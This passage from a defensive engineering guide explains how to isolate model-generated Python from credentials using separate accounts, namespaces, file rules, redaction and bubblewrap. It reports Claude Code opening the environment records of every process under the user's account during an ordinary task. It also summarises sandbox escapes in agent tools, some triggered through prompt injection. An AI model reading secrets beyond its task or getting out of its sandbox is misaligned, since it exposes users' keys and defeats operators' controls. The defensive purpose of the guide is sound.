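This needs no special privilege. According to *The Upstream Proxy*, a third-party analysis by oldeucryptoboi, Claude Code's remote sessions make the same call just after reading a session token, so that a hijacked command cannot attach a debugger and search for the token. But a new program normally starts as dumpable, so its record is open until the call runs. The flag also protects only one process. If a developer exports a key in a shell, every program started from that shell, including the editor and the database client, has a copy in its own record. A namespace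 or a separate account protects all of them.

An auditor can look for exposed records without creating a new leak by comparing variable names instead of values. In a test report on GitHub, the tester listed the variable names in the records of processes run by the same user and measured the length of any value under a sensitive name, but never recorded the value. A control run with an empty environment confirmed that the code had not inherited the variable.

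### Grith's trace of two coding agents

Grith's *Claude Code Attempted 752 /proc/\*/environ Reads. 256 Succeeded. Codex* gives an idea of how much a single user account exposes. In March 2026, the company asked Claude Code 2.1.72 and Codex 0.113.0 to add input validation to one route of a Node.js web service. It ran both on an Ubuntu 24.04 machine under `strace`, which logs a program's system calls, and recorded every file that the agents and their subprocesses tried to open.

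Claude Code tried to open the environment records of 752 processes and succeeded with 256, which were all the processes running under the user's account. They included 56 Firefox processes, 27 shells and terminal sessions, seven other Claude Code sessions, a database client and the daemon that manages the system's stored passwords. In a second run it tried 756 and opened 254. Codex opened none in either run.

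Grith attributes the scan to the agent program, which it believes reads through `/proc` at start-up to get the variables of the shell that launched it. It calls this a reasonable engineering choice and says that Claude Code is not stealing secrets. The explanation is doubtful, since a program started from a terminal already inherits the shell's exported variables. Claude Code also opened the files that hold each process's name, state and command line, so it may have been listing the running processes. The trace is not enough to determine the reason for the scan, because it recorded which files the agents opened, but not what they read from them or did with the contents.

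Grith benefits from alarming numbers because it sells a competing control, a proxy that sits between an agent and the kernel and scores each operation. But it has published its test project and analysis scripts, and the repeat run makes the count credible for that machine and version. The finding matters for a code tool because any command that the model ran without a sandbox on that machine could have opened the same 256 records, whatever the agent's reason for opening them.

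Anthropic does not appear to have replied publicly. The nearest later change in its *Changelog* (2026) is in version 2.1.98, released on 9 April, which puts subprocesses on Linux in their own process namespace when the user sets `CLAUDE_CODE_SUBPROCESS_ENV_SCRUB`. This keeps the model's commands away from other processes' records, but the entry mentions neither Grith nor the agent's own behaviour at start-up.

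### Credential files

Many command-line tools keep credentials in the home directory. Amazon's tools use `~/.aws`, SSH keeps private keys in `~/.ssh`, and the package managers npm and pip can store registry passwords in `~/.npmrc` and `pip.conf`. Projects add their own, typically in a `.env` file of variables that the application loads when it starts. `.git/config`, which is easier to forget, can contain an access token in the address of a remote repository. Developers often consider `.env` safe because they exclude it from version control. UT Austin's *Protecting secrets* lists this as a common misunderstanding, since any program that can read the file gets the credentials in plaintext.

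Ordinary tools open credential files without being told to. In Grith's trace, both agents opened `~/.npmrc`, which holds a registry token, although the job involved no publishing. Each had run npm once, and npm reads its configuration whenever it starts.

Claude Code's sandbox leaves these credential files readable by default, and Anthropic says it has no built-in list of credentials to block. Users can add `deny` entries to `sandbox.credentials` for individual files and directories. Claude Code combines these entries from all the settings files it loads, and no file can remove another's entries.

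Blocking the home directory and then allowing the project is safer than listing credential files one by one:

```json
{
  "sandbox": {
    "enabled": true,
    "filesystem": {
      "denyRead": ["~/", "./.env"],
      "allowRead": ["."]
    }
  }
}
```

When rules overlap, the one with the narrower path applies, so commands can read the project except for its `.env` file. The configuration belongs in the project's `.claude/settings.json`, because in the user's settings file the dot would refer to `~/.claude`. Compilers and interpreters installed under the home directory will need their own entries.

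These rules do not cover everything that Claude Code runs. `denyRead` applies to shell commands but not to the built-in Read tool, which follows Claude Code's permission rules. A permission rule that denies `Read` for a path covers both, because Claude Code merges these rules into the sandbox's configuration. Hooks (commands that Claude Code runs automatically at set points) and local MCP servers run outside the sandbox with the user's full access. Claude may also retry a failed command outside the sandbox, usually after asking for approval. A user who relies on the file rules should set `allowUnsandboxedCommands` to false to prevent such retries, and `failIfUnavailable` to true so that Claude Code exits if the sandbox cannot start.

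Codex can block files by pattern. OpenAI's *linux sandbox* describes tests that apply the pattern `**/*.env`, run shell commands, and confirm that the contents of matching files do not reach the model. On Linux, Codex searches for matching files while building the sandbox and masks each one, including the real file behind a symbolic link. If the search fails, Codex does not build the sandbox. The pattern `**/*.env` misses names such as `.env.local`, which many web frameworks use.

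A secret in the project directory is harder to protect than one in the home directory because the code needs access to the project. Apache Magpie's *secure agent setup* describes its isolation as reducing the risk to the project tree without eliminating it. A code tool that analyses uploads avoids the problem by giving the code a directory that contains only those uploads. On a cloud machine, the metadata service can also issue credentials over the network. File rules don't block this, so the sandbox needs a rule that blocks connections to the service.

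### Login shells and saved snapshots

Grith's trace also shows that Codex used login shells, which ran `/etc/profile` and every script in `/etc/profile.d/` before each command. Turning off `allow_login_shell` stops this, but the model's code can still start a login shell itself or read a start-up script as a file. These scripts include `~/.bashrc` and `~/.zshrc`, where Anthropic suggests setting variables that should apply in every session. Setting `HOME` to an empty directory keeps a new shell from finding the user's scripts by default, but not the system-wide ones. The lasting fix is to remove the keys from the scripts and block the code from reading them.

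Running profile scripts for every command is slow, and a non-interactive login shell does not necessarily load everything a developer sees in a terminal. Bolin therefore co-wrote a change that added shell snapshots to Codex. Codex starts the user's shell once, saves its state, including exported variables, to a file, and loads that file before each later command. OpenAI's *fix(core) shell_snapshot multiline exports (#12642)* shows that the code listed every exported variable except those on an exclusion list.

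That list had two entries, `PWD` and `OLDPWD`, which hold the current and previous directories. In *The Shell Snapshot Blind Spot*, Vaughan describes two reports that users filed with the Codex project in July 2026. Issue 30971 showed that snapshots stored API keys as plain text under `~/.codex/shell_snapshots/`, and that taking a snapshot could trigger fingerprint prompts on a Mac because the start-up script called a password manager. Issue 32327 included a patch that would exclude well-known credential names and patterns such as `*_TOKEN` for every supported shell.

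OpenAI has since dealt with part of the problem. Navigara's *viyatb-oai* (2026), a log of one Codex developer's work, reproduces the description of a 15 October commit for Zsh commands run on a remote machine. Codex now replaces credentials with placeholders before it loads a snapshot there. If it can't do that safely, it warns the user and starts the shell with the real values. The description doesn't mention snapshot files for local commands, and it is unclear whether OpenAI adopted the July patch.

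Vaughan recommends restricting access to the snapshot files to their owner, but notes that the agent and its MCP servers can still read them because they run as that owner. His first recommendation, a stricter environment policy, does not remove credentials from the files. If Codex loads the snapshot into every command, as he describes, it may also restore variables that the policy had removed, so a builder should test for that. He suggests searching the snapshots for words such as "key" and "token" and replacing any credentials found. The search should print only file names (`grep -l`), since printing the matching lines would copy the secrets to the terminal and perhaps to the model.

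### Open files and sockets

If the host process runs in a terminal, the code can read whatever the user types there, because `subprocess` passes on standard input by default. `stdin=subprocess.DEVNULL` gives the code an empty input, and `start_new_session=True` detaches it from the terminal. Listing `/proc/self/fd` from within the code shows any other inherited descriptors. A clean Python process shows 0, 1 and 2, plus the one it opened to make the list.

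If a launcher uses Python's `multiprocessing` module with the "fork" start method, which was the default on Linux before Python 3.14, the child is a copy of the host process. It never loads a new program, so it keeps the host's memory, including every key, and its open database connections. Starting a new interpreter through `subprocess` avoids this.

Sockets are harder to close off. The SSH agent, the helper program behind `SSH_AUTH_SOCK`, marks itself as non-dumpable, so other processes under the same account can't read the private keys in its memory, but they can still use it to sign logins. Removing `SSH_AUTH_SOCK` hides the socket's location but leaves the socket open, and code under the same account can often find it in a temporary directory. The system keyring has a similar weakness. Grith notes that the keyring daemon's environment record contains the daemon's address, though not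 the stored passwords. The socket for Docker, a container manager, is more dangerous because a program that can use it can usually gain full control of the machine.

Rules on internet connections don't cover Unix domain sockets, which exist as files on the local disk. A sandbox can hide their directories from the code or block the system call that creates this kind of socket. On Linux, Claude Code can block the call with an optional filter. Version 2.1.92, released on 4 April 2026, restored the blocking by including a helper program that some installations had lacked. On Windows machines running Linux through WSL2, the filter also prevents sandboxed commands from starting Windows programs outside the sandbox, because WSL2 passes requests to start those programs through such a socket.

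Blocking sockets breaks some legitimate work, such as fetching code over SSH or building containers. Apache Magpie's *tools/agent-isolation/* includes a script that detects the resulting errors in a command's output and points the user to the relevant troubleshooting entry.

### Secrets in output

Error messages often carry credentials into the output returned to the model. A database library may include the full connection address, including the password, in an exception. When a command fails under `subprocess.run(..., check=True)`, Python's error message repeats the command's arguments. Errors in the host process are worse, because the host holds the real keys. If the launcher crashes, the code tool should return a generic message to the model and send the traceback to the operator's log.

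Output also persists on disk. Vaughan reports that Claude Code saves the contents of files it reads, including `.env` files, as plain text under `~/.claude/projects/`. Codex keeps login data, logs and sessions under `~/.codex` by default. Code that runs today may therefore have access to a secret that the agent read last month, even if the original file is now blocked. Until version 2.1.101, Claude Code's `/btw` command also wrote a copy of the entire conversation to disk on each use. The sandbox should block the code from reading both agents' state directories.

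Monitoring systems can hold further copies of credentials. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* explains that Codex can export user prompts and the results of tool runs to an organisation's logging system. Claude Code's `OTEL_LOG_RAW_API_BODIES` option exports complete model requests and responses. These records are useful for investigating incidents, but they also let anyone with access to the logs read whatever the code printed.

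Redaction reduces the damage. The third-party tool behind codex_recall's *redact.rs* looks for variable assignments and login tokens in saved text and replaces their values. Like any pattern filter, it misses a password printed on its own. A host process can do better for the credentials it holds, because it knows their exact values:

```python
def redact(text, secrets):
    for value in sorted(secrets, key=len, reverse=True):
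        if len(value) >= 8:
            text = text.replace(value, "[REDACTED]")
    return text
```

The function replaces longer secrets first, because replacing a short secret inside a longer one would leave the rest of the longer one visible. It skips very short values because they would match ordinary text. The launcher should call it on the output before any of it reaches the model or a log. This catches only accidental leaks, since hostile code can reverse or encode a key before printing it. If a real key appears in a transcript, its owner should replace it, because deleting the line does not delete other copies.

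### Paths, closures and checks

The checks use fake credentials, and the code tool should run them in the same way as it runs the model's code.

| Path | Closure | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Environment records in `/proc` | Separate account, or process namespace with a fresh `/proc`; non-dumpable host process as an extra layer | Start the host with a fake variable; the code finds its name in no record |
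| Credential files in the home directory | Deny the home directory and allow only what the code needs | Opening a planted file in `~/.aws` fails, from the shell and from the agent's file tool |
| `.env` and `.git/config` in the project | Move secrets out of the project; deny what must stay | Opening `.env` and `.env.local` fails |
| Login shells | No keys in start-up scripts; `allow_login_shell = false` in Codex; empty `HOME` | A login shell started by the code lists no variable name that the builder did not expect |
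| Shell snapshots and transcripts | Deny the agent's state directories; delete old files and replace any key found in them | Export a fake key and run a session; the code cannot open the state directories |
| Inherited descriptors | New interpreter through `subprocess`; empty standard input | `/proc/self/fd` lists 0, 1, 2 and the descriptor used for listing |
| SSH agent, keyring and Docker sockets | Separate account; socket directories out of view; filter on local sockets | `ssh-add -l` fails even with `SSH_AUTH_SOCK` set to the real path |
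| Tracebacks, logs and model context | Generic errors from the host; redaction of exact values | Print a fake key registered with the redactor; it appears in no transcript, log or monitoring record |

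## Deciding how far to rely on restrictions inside Python

Separate accounts, namespaces and file rules all depend on the operating system. Many code tools instead try to block dangerous operations within Python, either by checking the model's code before it runs or by limiting what the interpreter can do. These language-level restrictions need no special privileges or container, and they prevent many accidents. However, people who tried to escape them have usually succeeded, so a builder should not rely on one alone to protect a credential.

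### Checking the code before it runs

The simplest check searches the source text for forbidden words. A launcher might reject any program that contains `os.`, because Python's `os` module can read environment variables, delete files and start programs. This search also rejects the harmless expression `pos.x`, and it misses dangerous code that uses other words. NVIDIA's *Sandboxing Agentic AI Workflows with WebAssembly* describes a pattern that blocks `os` but misses `subprocess`, which can also start programs.

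A better check works on the syntax tree, a structured form of the program in which each import, function call and assignment is a separate node. Python's `ast` module builds the tree without running the code. This function lists the modules that a program imports:

```python
import ast

def imports(source):
    for node in ast.walk(ast.parse(source)):
        if isinstance(node, ast.Import):
            yield from (item.name for item in node.names)
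        elif isinstance(node, ast.ImportFrom):
            yield node.module or "."

print(list(imports("import pandas as pd\nfrom os import path")))
```

It prints `['pandas', 'os']`, and a variable called `pos` or a comment that mentions `os` won't change the result. But Python code can build a name at runtime and then import or call whatever has that name, which no check beforehand can reliably predict. The syntax tree of a ten-line script also leaves out the code of the libraries it imports.

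PandasAI, a library that turns questions about a table into Python code, had a filter of this kind. NVIDIA's red team, which attacks the company's systems to test them, got past it because the permitted libraries had imported other libraries, which the generated code could then reach through them. An outside researcher had publicly reported a first problem in April 2023. NVIDIA reported more in June 2024, and the maintainers released mitigations in July, but a new demonstration in November still got past them. The flaw received the public identifier CVE-2024-12366 in February 2025. The maintainers have since added a second language model that judges whether code is safe, though NVIDIA expects attackers to get around that too. They have also added an extension that runs the code in a container.

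### Taking away functions and modules

Other restrictions apply while the code runs. Python finds functions such as `open` and `print` in a dictionary of built-ins, and a program that runs code with `exec` can supply a shorter dictionary:

```python
allowed = {"len": len, "sum": sum, "print": print}
exec(code, {"__builtins__": allowed})
```

If the code calls `open`, it stops with a `NameError`. An auditor should look out for `exec(code, {})`, which restricts nothing even though it looks stricter. Python adds the full set of built-ins whenever the dictionary has no `__builtins__` entry.

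The same dictionary controls imports, because the `import` statement calls its `__import__` function. The host can replace that function with one that accepts only certain modules. Deciding which modules are safe is harder. For example, a tool for analysing spreadsheets needs pandas, which can read and write files.

Ben Williams of the security company NCC Group found this problem in teaching material for smolagents, a library from the AI company Hugging Face for agents that act by writing Python. By default, smolagents permits eleven modules, such as `math`, `re` and `datetime`. An example in Hugging Face's agents course, which had over 100,000 sign-ups, added six more, including `pandas`, `numpy` and `json`. In *Autonomous AI Agents*, Williams (2025) gave an agent the same six and asked it to read and write source files without using `open` or `os`. The agent did both in his tests, though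 not every time, and could have read a key file in the same way. Its code broke no rule of the restricted interpreter, because reading files is an ordinary use of the libraries the developer had allowed.

### Interpreting or rewriting the code

A stricter design does not hand the code to Python's interpreter at all. The host parses it and carries out each operation itself, refusing any that it doesn't recognise. For arithmetic, this takes a few lines:

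```python
import ast, operator

OPS = {ast.Add: operator.add, ast.Sub: operator.sub,
       ast.Mult: operator.mul, ast.Div: operator.truediv}

def evaluate(node):
    if isinstance(node, ast.Constant) and type(node.value) in (int, float):
        return node.value
    if isinstance(node, ast.BinOp) and type(node.op) in OPS:
        return OPS[type(node.op)](evaluate(node.left), evaluate(node.right))
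    raise ValueError("only arithmetic on numbers is allowed")

print(evaluate(ast.parse("1 + 2 * 3", mode="eval").body))
```

This prints 7. The evaluator rejects function calls, attributes and imports. It also rejects `-3`, because it doesn't implement unary minus, and powers, because a short expression with repeated powers can use up all the memory. With a limit on input length, an evaluator this small is a reasonable boundary for a calculator, because its expressions can produce only numbers.

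The local executor in smolagents extends the same idea to most of the Python language. According to Hugging Face's *Secure code execution*, it loads the syntax tree and executes it operation by operation. It blocks modules that the developer has not authorised, stops a `while` loop after a million iterations and raises an error for any operation it does not define. Permitted modules can also give access to dangerous ones. Python's `random` module, for instance, keeps a reference to `os` for its own use, and the executor blocks code from using that reference. Hugging Face has also announced a check on every value that an operation returns, which allows numbers, strings and lists but blocks dangerous functions and modules.

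If an interpreter supports attributes, function calls and real libraries, its rules have to cover everything code can do with them. Hugging Face acknowledged that its executor was not completely secure, and gave the example of code that uses a permitted image library to fill the disk with thousands of pictures without breaking a rule.

RestrictedPython, a library from the Zope web application server, rewrites code before Python runs it. It rejects some parts of the language and any name that begins with an underscore, and it replaces sensitive operations with calls to guard functions. For example, reading `order.total` becomes a call to `_getattr_` with the object and the name `total`. The host application supplies `_getattr_` and decides which attributes to allow. This suits an application in which administrators write short pricing rules for a few known objects. A large data library is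 much harder to support, because the host has to judge every object and method in it. A developer may also supply Python's ordinary `getattr` as the guard, which leaves the underscore rule as the main protection.

### Why hostile code gets out

Python objects hold references to other objects. A number refers to its type, a type to its parent types, a function to the variables of the module that defined it, and an error to the chain of function calls that led to it. Debuggers, testing tools and ordinary programs depend on these links. If a restriction removes the name `open`, the function remains in memory, and hostile code can look for a chain of links from a permitted object to the function. The defender has to find and close every chain, including those that new versions of Python add.

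The interpreter itself also needs the dangerous functions. *PEP 578*, a Python design document (Dower, 2018), gives the example of compiling text into runnable code. Removing that ability completely stops Python from importing modules from source files, but keeping it for imports leaves sandboxed code too many indirect ways to reach it.

Finally, the restriction runs in the same process as the code it restricts and shares its memory. In one of NVIDIA's demonstrations against PandasAI, the generated code added an entry to a list of permitted attributes, which was an ordinary Python list it could reach. Even a restriction with no such opening depends on the Python interpreter, a large C program. The two main source directories of Python 3.4 held more than 126,000 lines of C, and a memory error in any of them might let code overwrite the data that the restriction relies on. Language-level sandboxes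 still depend on a lot of C code even if, as their supporters sometimes answer, they expose only a few simple types. D'Aprano (2016), in *Challenge*, quotes an exchange in which the Python developer Victor Stinner replied that text strings alone bring in about 20,000 lines.

For credentials, the shared process matters more than anything else on this list. The local executor in smolagents runs code inside the host process, so an environment allowlist never applies, and code that escapes can reach the host's keys. Running the same restricted interpreter in a child process with a filtered environment adds little overhead and leaves escaped code much less to steal.

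### Python's own attempts at a sandbox

Python once shipped with a sandbox module, `rexec`, which ran untrusted code with a reduced set of built-ins and a list of permitted modules. Another module, `Bastion`, gave that code limited access to selected objects. Grail, a web browser written in Python, used both to run small programs from web pages, a problem much like running code from a model. The *rexec* documentation lists `open`, `reload` and `__import__` as forbidden built-ins. The replacement for `open` blocked writing but allowed reading any file by default, so even a flawless `rexec` would have left the user's key files readable unless the developer changed that rule.

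Python 2.2 then introduced a new kind of class, which gave code new ways to get around the restrictions. According to Python's *Restricted Execution*, the developers disabled both modules in Python 2.3 because of "various known and not readily fixable security holes". Python 3 removed `rexec`.

Stinner tried again in 2010. A developer known as Tav had written a small sandbox that hid sensitive attributes, and had challenged Python's core developers to break it, which they quickly did. Stinner thought the idea could work with more protections, and released pysandbox 1.0 that June. Three months later, somebody found a way to alter the dictionary of built-ins. Stinner blocked the dictionary operations it used, but almost at once somebody found another way. In 2013, a security challenge produced two more escapes in less than a day. One got Python to print lines from any file on the disk in a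 syntax error message, which would be enough to read a stored key. The other started from an error and followed the chain of function calls back to the trusted code's variables.

Stinner repaired both and then gave up pysandbox. In *The pysandbox project is broken*, Stinner (2013) concluded that the design was at fault, as other developers had told him, because a single bug anywhere in Python was enough to escape. The protections had also made the sandbox nearly useless. Code could not delete an entry from a dictionary, and he judged anything more complex than `1+(2*3)` impractical. He recommended putting the whole Python process inside an external sandbox, and a notice at the top of pysandbox's description now gives the same advice. Coghlan (2013), another core developer, replied in *The pysandbox project is broken* that the only sandboxes he even remotely trusted were platform-level ones,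 such as Linux containers.

Audit hooks, which arrived in Python 3.8, look like another attempt but have a different purpose. A hook is a function that Python calls when code is about to do something notable, such as open a file, import a module or make a connection:

```python
import sys
sys.addaudithook(lambda event, args: event == "open" and print("opening", args[0]))
open("/dev/null").close()
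```

The last line causes the hook to print `opening /dev/null`. A hook can also stop an operation by raising an error, and Python offers no function for removing hooks. Dower nevertheless ruled out using them as a security boundary, writing in the proposal that "This is not sandboxing" and explaining that the usual aim is to log what happens. Hostile code can easily disable or get around hooks that a program adds from Python. Even developers who add a hook in C, before the interpreter starts, also have to remove or closely watch modules that can change memory directly.

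After the organisers of a hacking contest built a challenge around a sandbox made of audit hooks, Python's security team received several reports of "vulnerabilities" in it. Stinner, posting as vstinner (2021), pointed out that the design had explicitly excluded this use. Hooks are still useful for detecting that a spreadsheet script has tried to open `~/.aws/credentials`, provided that a separate control blocks the attempt.

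### Advisories on smolagents, CrewAI and n8n

Recent agent tools have repeated these failures. In smolagents, OSV's *CVE-2025-5120* (2025) describes code escaping the sandbox by using permitted modules and functions to run anything on the host. Just over five weeks later, OSV's *CVE-2025-9959* (2025) attributed another escape to incomplete checks on attributes whose names begin and end with two underscores, many of which link objects to one another. An attacker had to use prompt injection to make the agent write the exploit code. In 2026, Corgea's *Hugging Face Smolagents has an Injection issue* reported that the fix had missed some cases in how the executor handles function calls, `with` statements and assignments such as `+=`. It also said that an exploit was already public and that Hugging Face had not answered the person who reported the flaw.

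Hugging Face's documentation has become blunter over the same period. The older guide called the local executor a more secure interpreter and "a first layer of security", but warned about its limits. *Python code executors*, for version 1.26.0, states that the executor "is not a security sandbox" and directs anyone with untrusted code to a remote executor.

CrewAI, a framework for building teams of agents, had a Code Interpreter tool that ran Python in a Docker container, which is a proper boundary, but quietly fell back to a restricted mode inside Python if it could not reach Docker. CERT/CC's *CrewAI contains multiple vulnerabilities including SSRF, RCE and local file read* (2026) explains that this mode blocked a list of modules that did not include `ctypes`, which lets Python code call C functions directly. CrewAI's developers first planned to add `ctypes` to the list and to consider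 an option to refuse to run code without Docker. By 20 May 2026, they had removed the whole tool and were directing users to external sandboxes. An auditor can test any tool for this kind of fallback by stopping the container service on a test machine and checking that the tool refuses to run code.

n8n, a platform for automating workflows, lets users add steps written in Python. Its current runner checks the syntax tree and restricts what the code can use. In January 2026, MITRE's *CVE-2026-0863* (2026) recorded that a user with basic permissions could combine string formatting with error handling to get past these restrictions. How much that mattered depended on a setting. In n8n's "internal" mode, which is the default, the attacker could take over the entire installation. In "external" mode, the code escaped from the Python restrictions but was still in a separate container, away from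 the main program. The language-level flaw was identical in both cases, and the container made the difference.

More escapes from the same runner followed. GitLab's *CVE-2026-25115* (2026) described one in February, and NVD's *CVE-2026-27494* traced another to built-in objects that n8n had not restricted enough. OSV's *CVE-2026-42234* and, in June, INCIBE's *CVE-2026-49444* (2026) described later ones. NVD warned that even in external mode, an attacker might reach other tasks on the same runner, whose data may belong to other users.

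A sixth flaw let code bypass the syntax-tree check and read the internal variables of the program that ran it. If the operator had set `N8N_BLOCK_RUNNER_ENV_ACCESS` to false, the flaw also exposed the runner's environment variables, according to GitLab's *GHSA-jwm3-qcfw-c5pp* (2026). INCIBE's *CVE-2026-56777* (2026) rates the flaw as only medium, but with that setting it would have exposed any database password stored there.

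| Tool and flaw | Affected versions | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| smolagents, CVE-2025-5120 | 1.14.0 | 1.17.0 |
| smolagents, CVE-2025-9959 | before 1.21.0 | 1.21.0, later found incomplete |
| smolagents, CVE-2026-4963 (the incomplete repair) | seen in 1.25.0.dev0 | no fixed version listed; use a remote executor |
| CrewAI, CVE-2026-2275 | releases that include the Code Interpreter tool | a release without the tool, and an external sandbox |
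| n8n, CVE-2026-0863 | before 1.123.14; 2.0.0 to 2.3.4; 2.4.0 and 2.4.1 | 1.123.14, 2.3.5 or 2.4.2 |
| n8n, CVE-2026-56777 | before 2.25.7; 2.26.0 and 2.26.1 | 2.25.7 or 2.26.2 |

The last row also covers the other n8n flaws, because they were fixed in earlier versions. Six flaws in about half a year is a lot for one component. The count is high partly because researchers looked closely at n8n after the first discovery, so it is a poor measure of how n8n compares with other tools. Still, an operator who relies on such a checker will probably have to patch it often.

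### Python inside WebAssembly

WebAssembly is a format for programs that run on a small virtual machine, usually inside a web browser. A WebAssembly program can do calculations in its own block of memory, but it can open a file or a network connection only if the program that embeds it provides host functions for doing so. Pyodide is CPython, the standard Python interpreter, compiled to WebAssembly.

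This boundary differs from those above because it contains the whole interpreter. Code that finds every hidden link between Python objects, or corrupts the interpreter's memory, is still confined to the WebAssembly program. The protection therefore depends on the host functions. Pyodide's are powerful because they give Python access to the surrounding JavaScript, so that it can draw on a web page or download data. A browser confines that JavaScript, but on a server it may run in Node.js, which can read files, start other programs and read the host's environment variables.

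n8n's earlier Python step had exactly this weakness. It used Pyodide on the server, and BeyondMachines' *Critical sandbox bypass reported in n8n automation platform* gives the cause as a failure to isolate the Python code from Node.js. Anyone who could edit a workflow could run commands with n8n's own privileges. NVD's *CVE-2025-68668* lists versions from 1.0.0 up to, but not including, 2.0.0 as affected. The repair was to change the design. As Corgea's *n8n Vulnerable to Arbitrary Command Execution in Pyodide based Python Code Node* explains, version 2.0.0 made the native Python runner the default, on the grounds that it offered more secure isolation. That is the runner in which researchers then found the six flaws of 2026. Operators who cannot upgrade can turn off Python with `N8N_PYTHON_ENABLED=false` in versions from 1.104.0.

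A server can run Pyodide more safely under Deno, a JavaScript runtime that blocks access to files, the network and environment variables unless the launcher grants it. Those permissions are then the real boundary, so an auditor should read the command that starts Deno and question each permission it grants. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Mcp-Run-Python package* records that mcp-run-python, a project that offers agents a Python tool, gave Deno permissions that let code connect to services on the local machine. The project also left the JavaScript bridge open, so the code could take over the server that hosted the tool and, for example, replace its other tools with malicious ones. NVD's *CVE-2026-25905* notes that the developers have archived the project and are unlikely to fix it, so the remedy is to replace it.

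DSPy, a framework for building programs around language models, also runs Pyodide under Deno. It makes Deno ignore configuration files in the working directory, because a `package.json` file there, perhaps from an upload, could make Deno load a copy of Pyodide other than the one DSPy's developers chose.

NVIDIA's design runs the code in the user's browser instead of on the server. The server sends the user's question to the model, puts the Python code it receives in a web page with Pyodide, and sends the page to the browser, where the code draws the chart. Because the code runs on the user's machine, it cannot reach the server's keys, files or internal network, or another user's data. The operator also saves the cost of running the code. NVIDIA presents this design as lighter than virtual machines and more robust than text filters, which seems right for charts and small calculations.

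The user's browser has its own secrets, though. If the page belongs to a site where the user has logged in, the code may be able to use that login through the JavaScript bridge. The developer can prevent this by placing Pyodide in an `iframe` (a page within the page) with the attribute `sandbox="allow-scripts"` and without `allow-same-origin`, so the browser treats it as a different site. The page should not contain any API keys. If the agent needs the code's output for its next step, the browser must send it back to the server, which has to treat it as untrusted input because the user can alter it.

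Some Python programs do not work in this setting. A browser page cannot start other programs, which rules out `subprocess`, and it cannot open raw network connections, so an ordinary PostgreSQL driver fails. The code can read only the files that the page puts in a private, in-memory file system. Pyodide's installer, micropip, can fetch packages from Python's public index, including many with parts written in C, but those parts must already be compiled for WebAssembly. Plotly works, as NVIDIA's example shows, but a company's internal library with compiled code probably won't until a developer builds it for WebAssembly.

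### Using the restrictions for what they do well

Restrictions inside Python can be worth having even if they cannot stop an attacker. Most model-written code is not hostile, and many failures are infinite loops, missing packages or careless deletions. Hugging Face reported using its local executor for a variety of tasks without seeing damage, which is decent evidence about everyday mistakes but weak evidence about attacks. The executor also starts immediately and keeps its variables between steps, whereas a container takes time to start and uses memory while it runs.

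Restrictions inside Python also produce clearer errors. When code tries to import `os`, the smolagents error message names the refused module and lists the permitted ones, so the model can usually rewrite its code on the next attempt. An operating-system limit may produce only "Permission denied", or kill the process with no message. Stinner (2010), in *Challenge*, quotes a mailing-list participant who guessed that Google used both kinds of limit for the Python programs it hosted, with the Python sandbox "mostly there to inform you about what you can and can't do" and the operating system providing the security.

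A builder can copy that division of labour. The syntax-tree check runs first and returns a helpful message. The code then runs in an ordinary interpreter, in a child process with a filtered environment and operating-system limits. Deeply nested code can crash Python's parser, so the check should also run in a child process or reject very long input. The check can be lenient because security does not depend on it. If it blocks too much, the model may spend effort getting around it, and users will ask for exceptions like the six libraries in Hugging Face's course.

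When deciding which credentials to put near the code, the builder should assume that the restrictions inside Python have failed and that the code can do anything its process can. For an agent that uses smolagents' local executor, that usually includes reading the key for the model. Switching to a remote executor moves the code away from the key, but two settings can undo the benefit. Hugging Face's older guide passes the user's `HF_TOKEN` into the sandbox when several agents have to work there, because those agents call the model from inside it. Any code in the sandbox can then read the token. The other setting, `allow_pickle`, lets the host load data that the sandbox returns as a pickle, a Python format for storing objects. Loading a pickle can run code, so a hostile sandbox could use one to attack the host process. Hugging Face leaves the option off by default, and a builder should keep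 it off.

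## Confining the process with the operating system

A plain `subprocess.run` call gives the new Python process its own memory, but the process keeps the launcher's user account and its access to files and the network. Linux can restrict these. The launcher applies the limits before the model's code starts, and the kernel enforces them from outside the interpreter, so code that escapes a language-level restriction is still confined.

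### A separate user and no new privileges

Running the code under its own account prevents it from reading other processes' environment records. Ordinary file permissions also prevent it from opening files that only the developer's account may read, such as SSH private keys. The code can still open any file that every account may read. On some Linux systems that includes much of the home directory, so a project's `.env` file may be exposed until its owner runs `chmod 600` on it. A separate account also does not restrict network access.

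Some programs run with more privileges than the person who starts them. `sudo`, for example, carries a "setuid" mark that makes the kernel run it as root whoever launches it. A flaw in such a program, or a `sudo` rule that asks for no password, could give the code control of the whole machine. The `no_new_privs` flag prevents this. The kernel ignores setuid marks for a process that has the flag and for every process it starts, and none of them can clear it. The standard command `setpriv` sets the flag:

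```sh
setpriv --no-new-privs grep NoNewPrivs /proc/self/status
```

This prints `NoNewPrivs: 1`. A launcher that uses `sudo` to switch accounts has to do so before setting this flag, because `sudo` no longer works afterwards. An ordinary process also has to set the flag before it can apply Landlock rules or a seccomp filter.

### Namespaces with bubblewrap

Linux has separate namespaces for mounted files, processes, the network, user IDs, communication between processes and the host name. The mount namespace protects credentials the most, because code cannot open a file that is missing from its view of the disk.

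bubblewrap, whose command is `bwrap`, creates namespaces without root privileges. According to Arch Linux's *bwrap* manual page, the sandbox starts with a completely empty file system in memory, and the launcher adds directories to it. The result is an allowlist for files. In this launcher, `code` and `scratch` mean the same as before:

```python
sandbox = ["bwrap", "--unshare-all", "--unshare-user", "--disable-userns",
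           "--ro-bind", "/usr", "/usr", "--symlink", "usr/bin", "/bin",
           "--symlink", "usr/lib", "/lib", "--symlink", "usr/lib64", "/lib64",
           "--proc", "/proc", "--dev", "/dev", "--tmpfs", "/tmp",
           "--bind", scratch, "/work", "--chdir", "/work",
           "--new-session", "--die-with-parent"]
env = {"PATH": "/usr/bin", "HOME": "/work", "LANG": "C.UTF-8"}
subprocess.run(sandbox + ["/usr/bin/python3", "-I", "-c", code],
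               env=env, stdin=subprocess.DEVNULL, timeout=60)
```

The code can read the programs and libraries in `/usr`. It can write to the scratch directory, which appears as `/work`, and to temporary space that disappears when the sandbox exits. The developer's home directory does not exist inside the sandbox. The symbolic links suit current versions of Debian, Ubuntu and Fedora. Python packages installed outside `/usr` need their own `--ro-bind`.

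`--unshare-all` creates the other namespaces, including a network namespace with no route to the outside. `--disable-userns` stops the code from creating further user namespaces, which it could use to change its view of the files. `--new-session` disconnects the sandbox from the terminal. Without it, sandboxed code may be able to send keystrokes to the terminal, which the user's shell would then run outside the sandbox (CVE-2017-5226). `--die-with-parent` makes the time limit dependable, because `subprocess.run` kills only the process it started when `timeout` expires, and a background process launched by the code could otherwise keep running.

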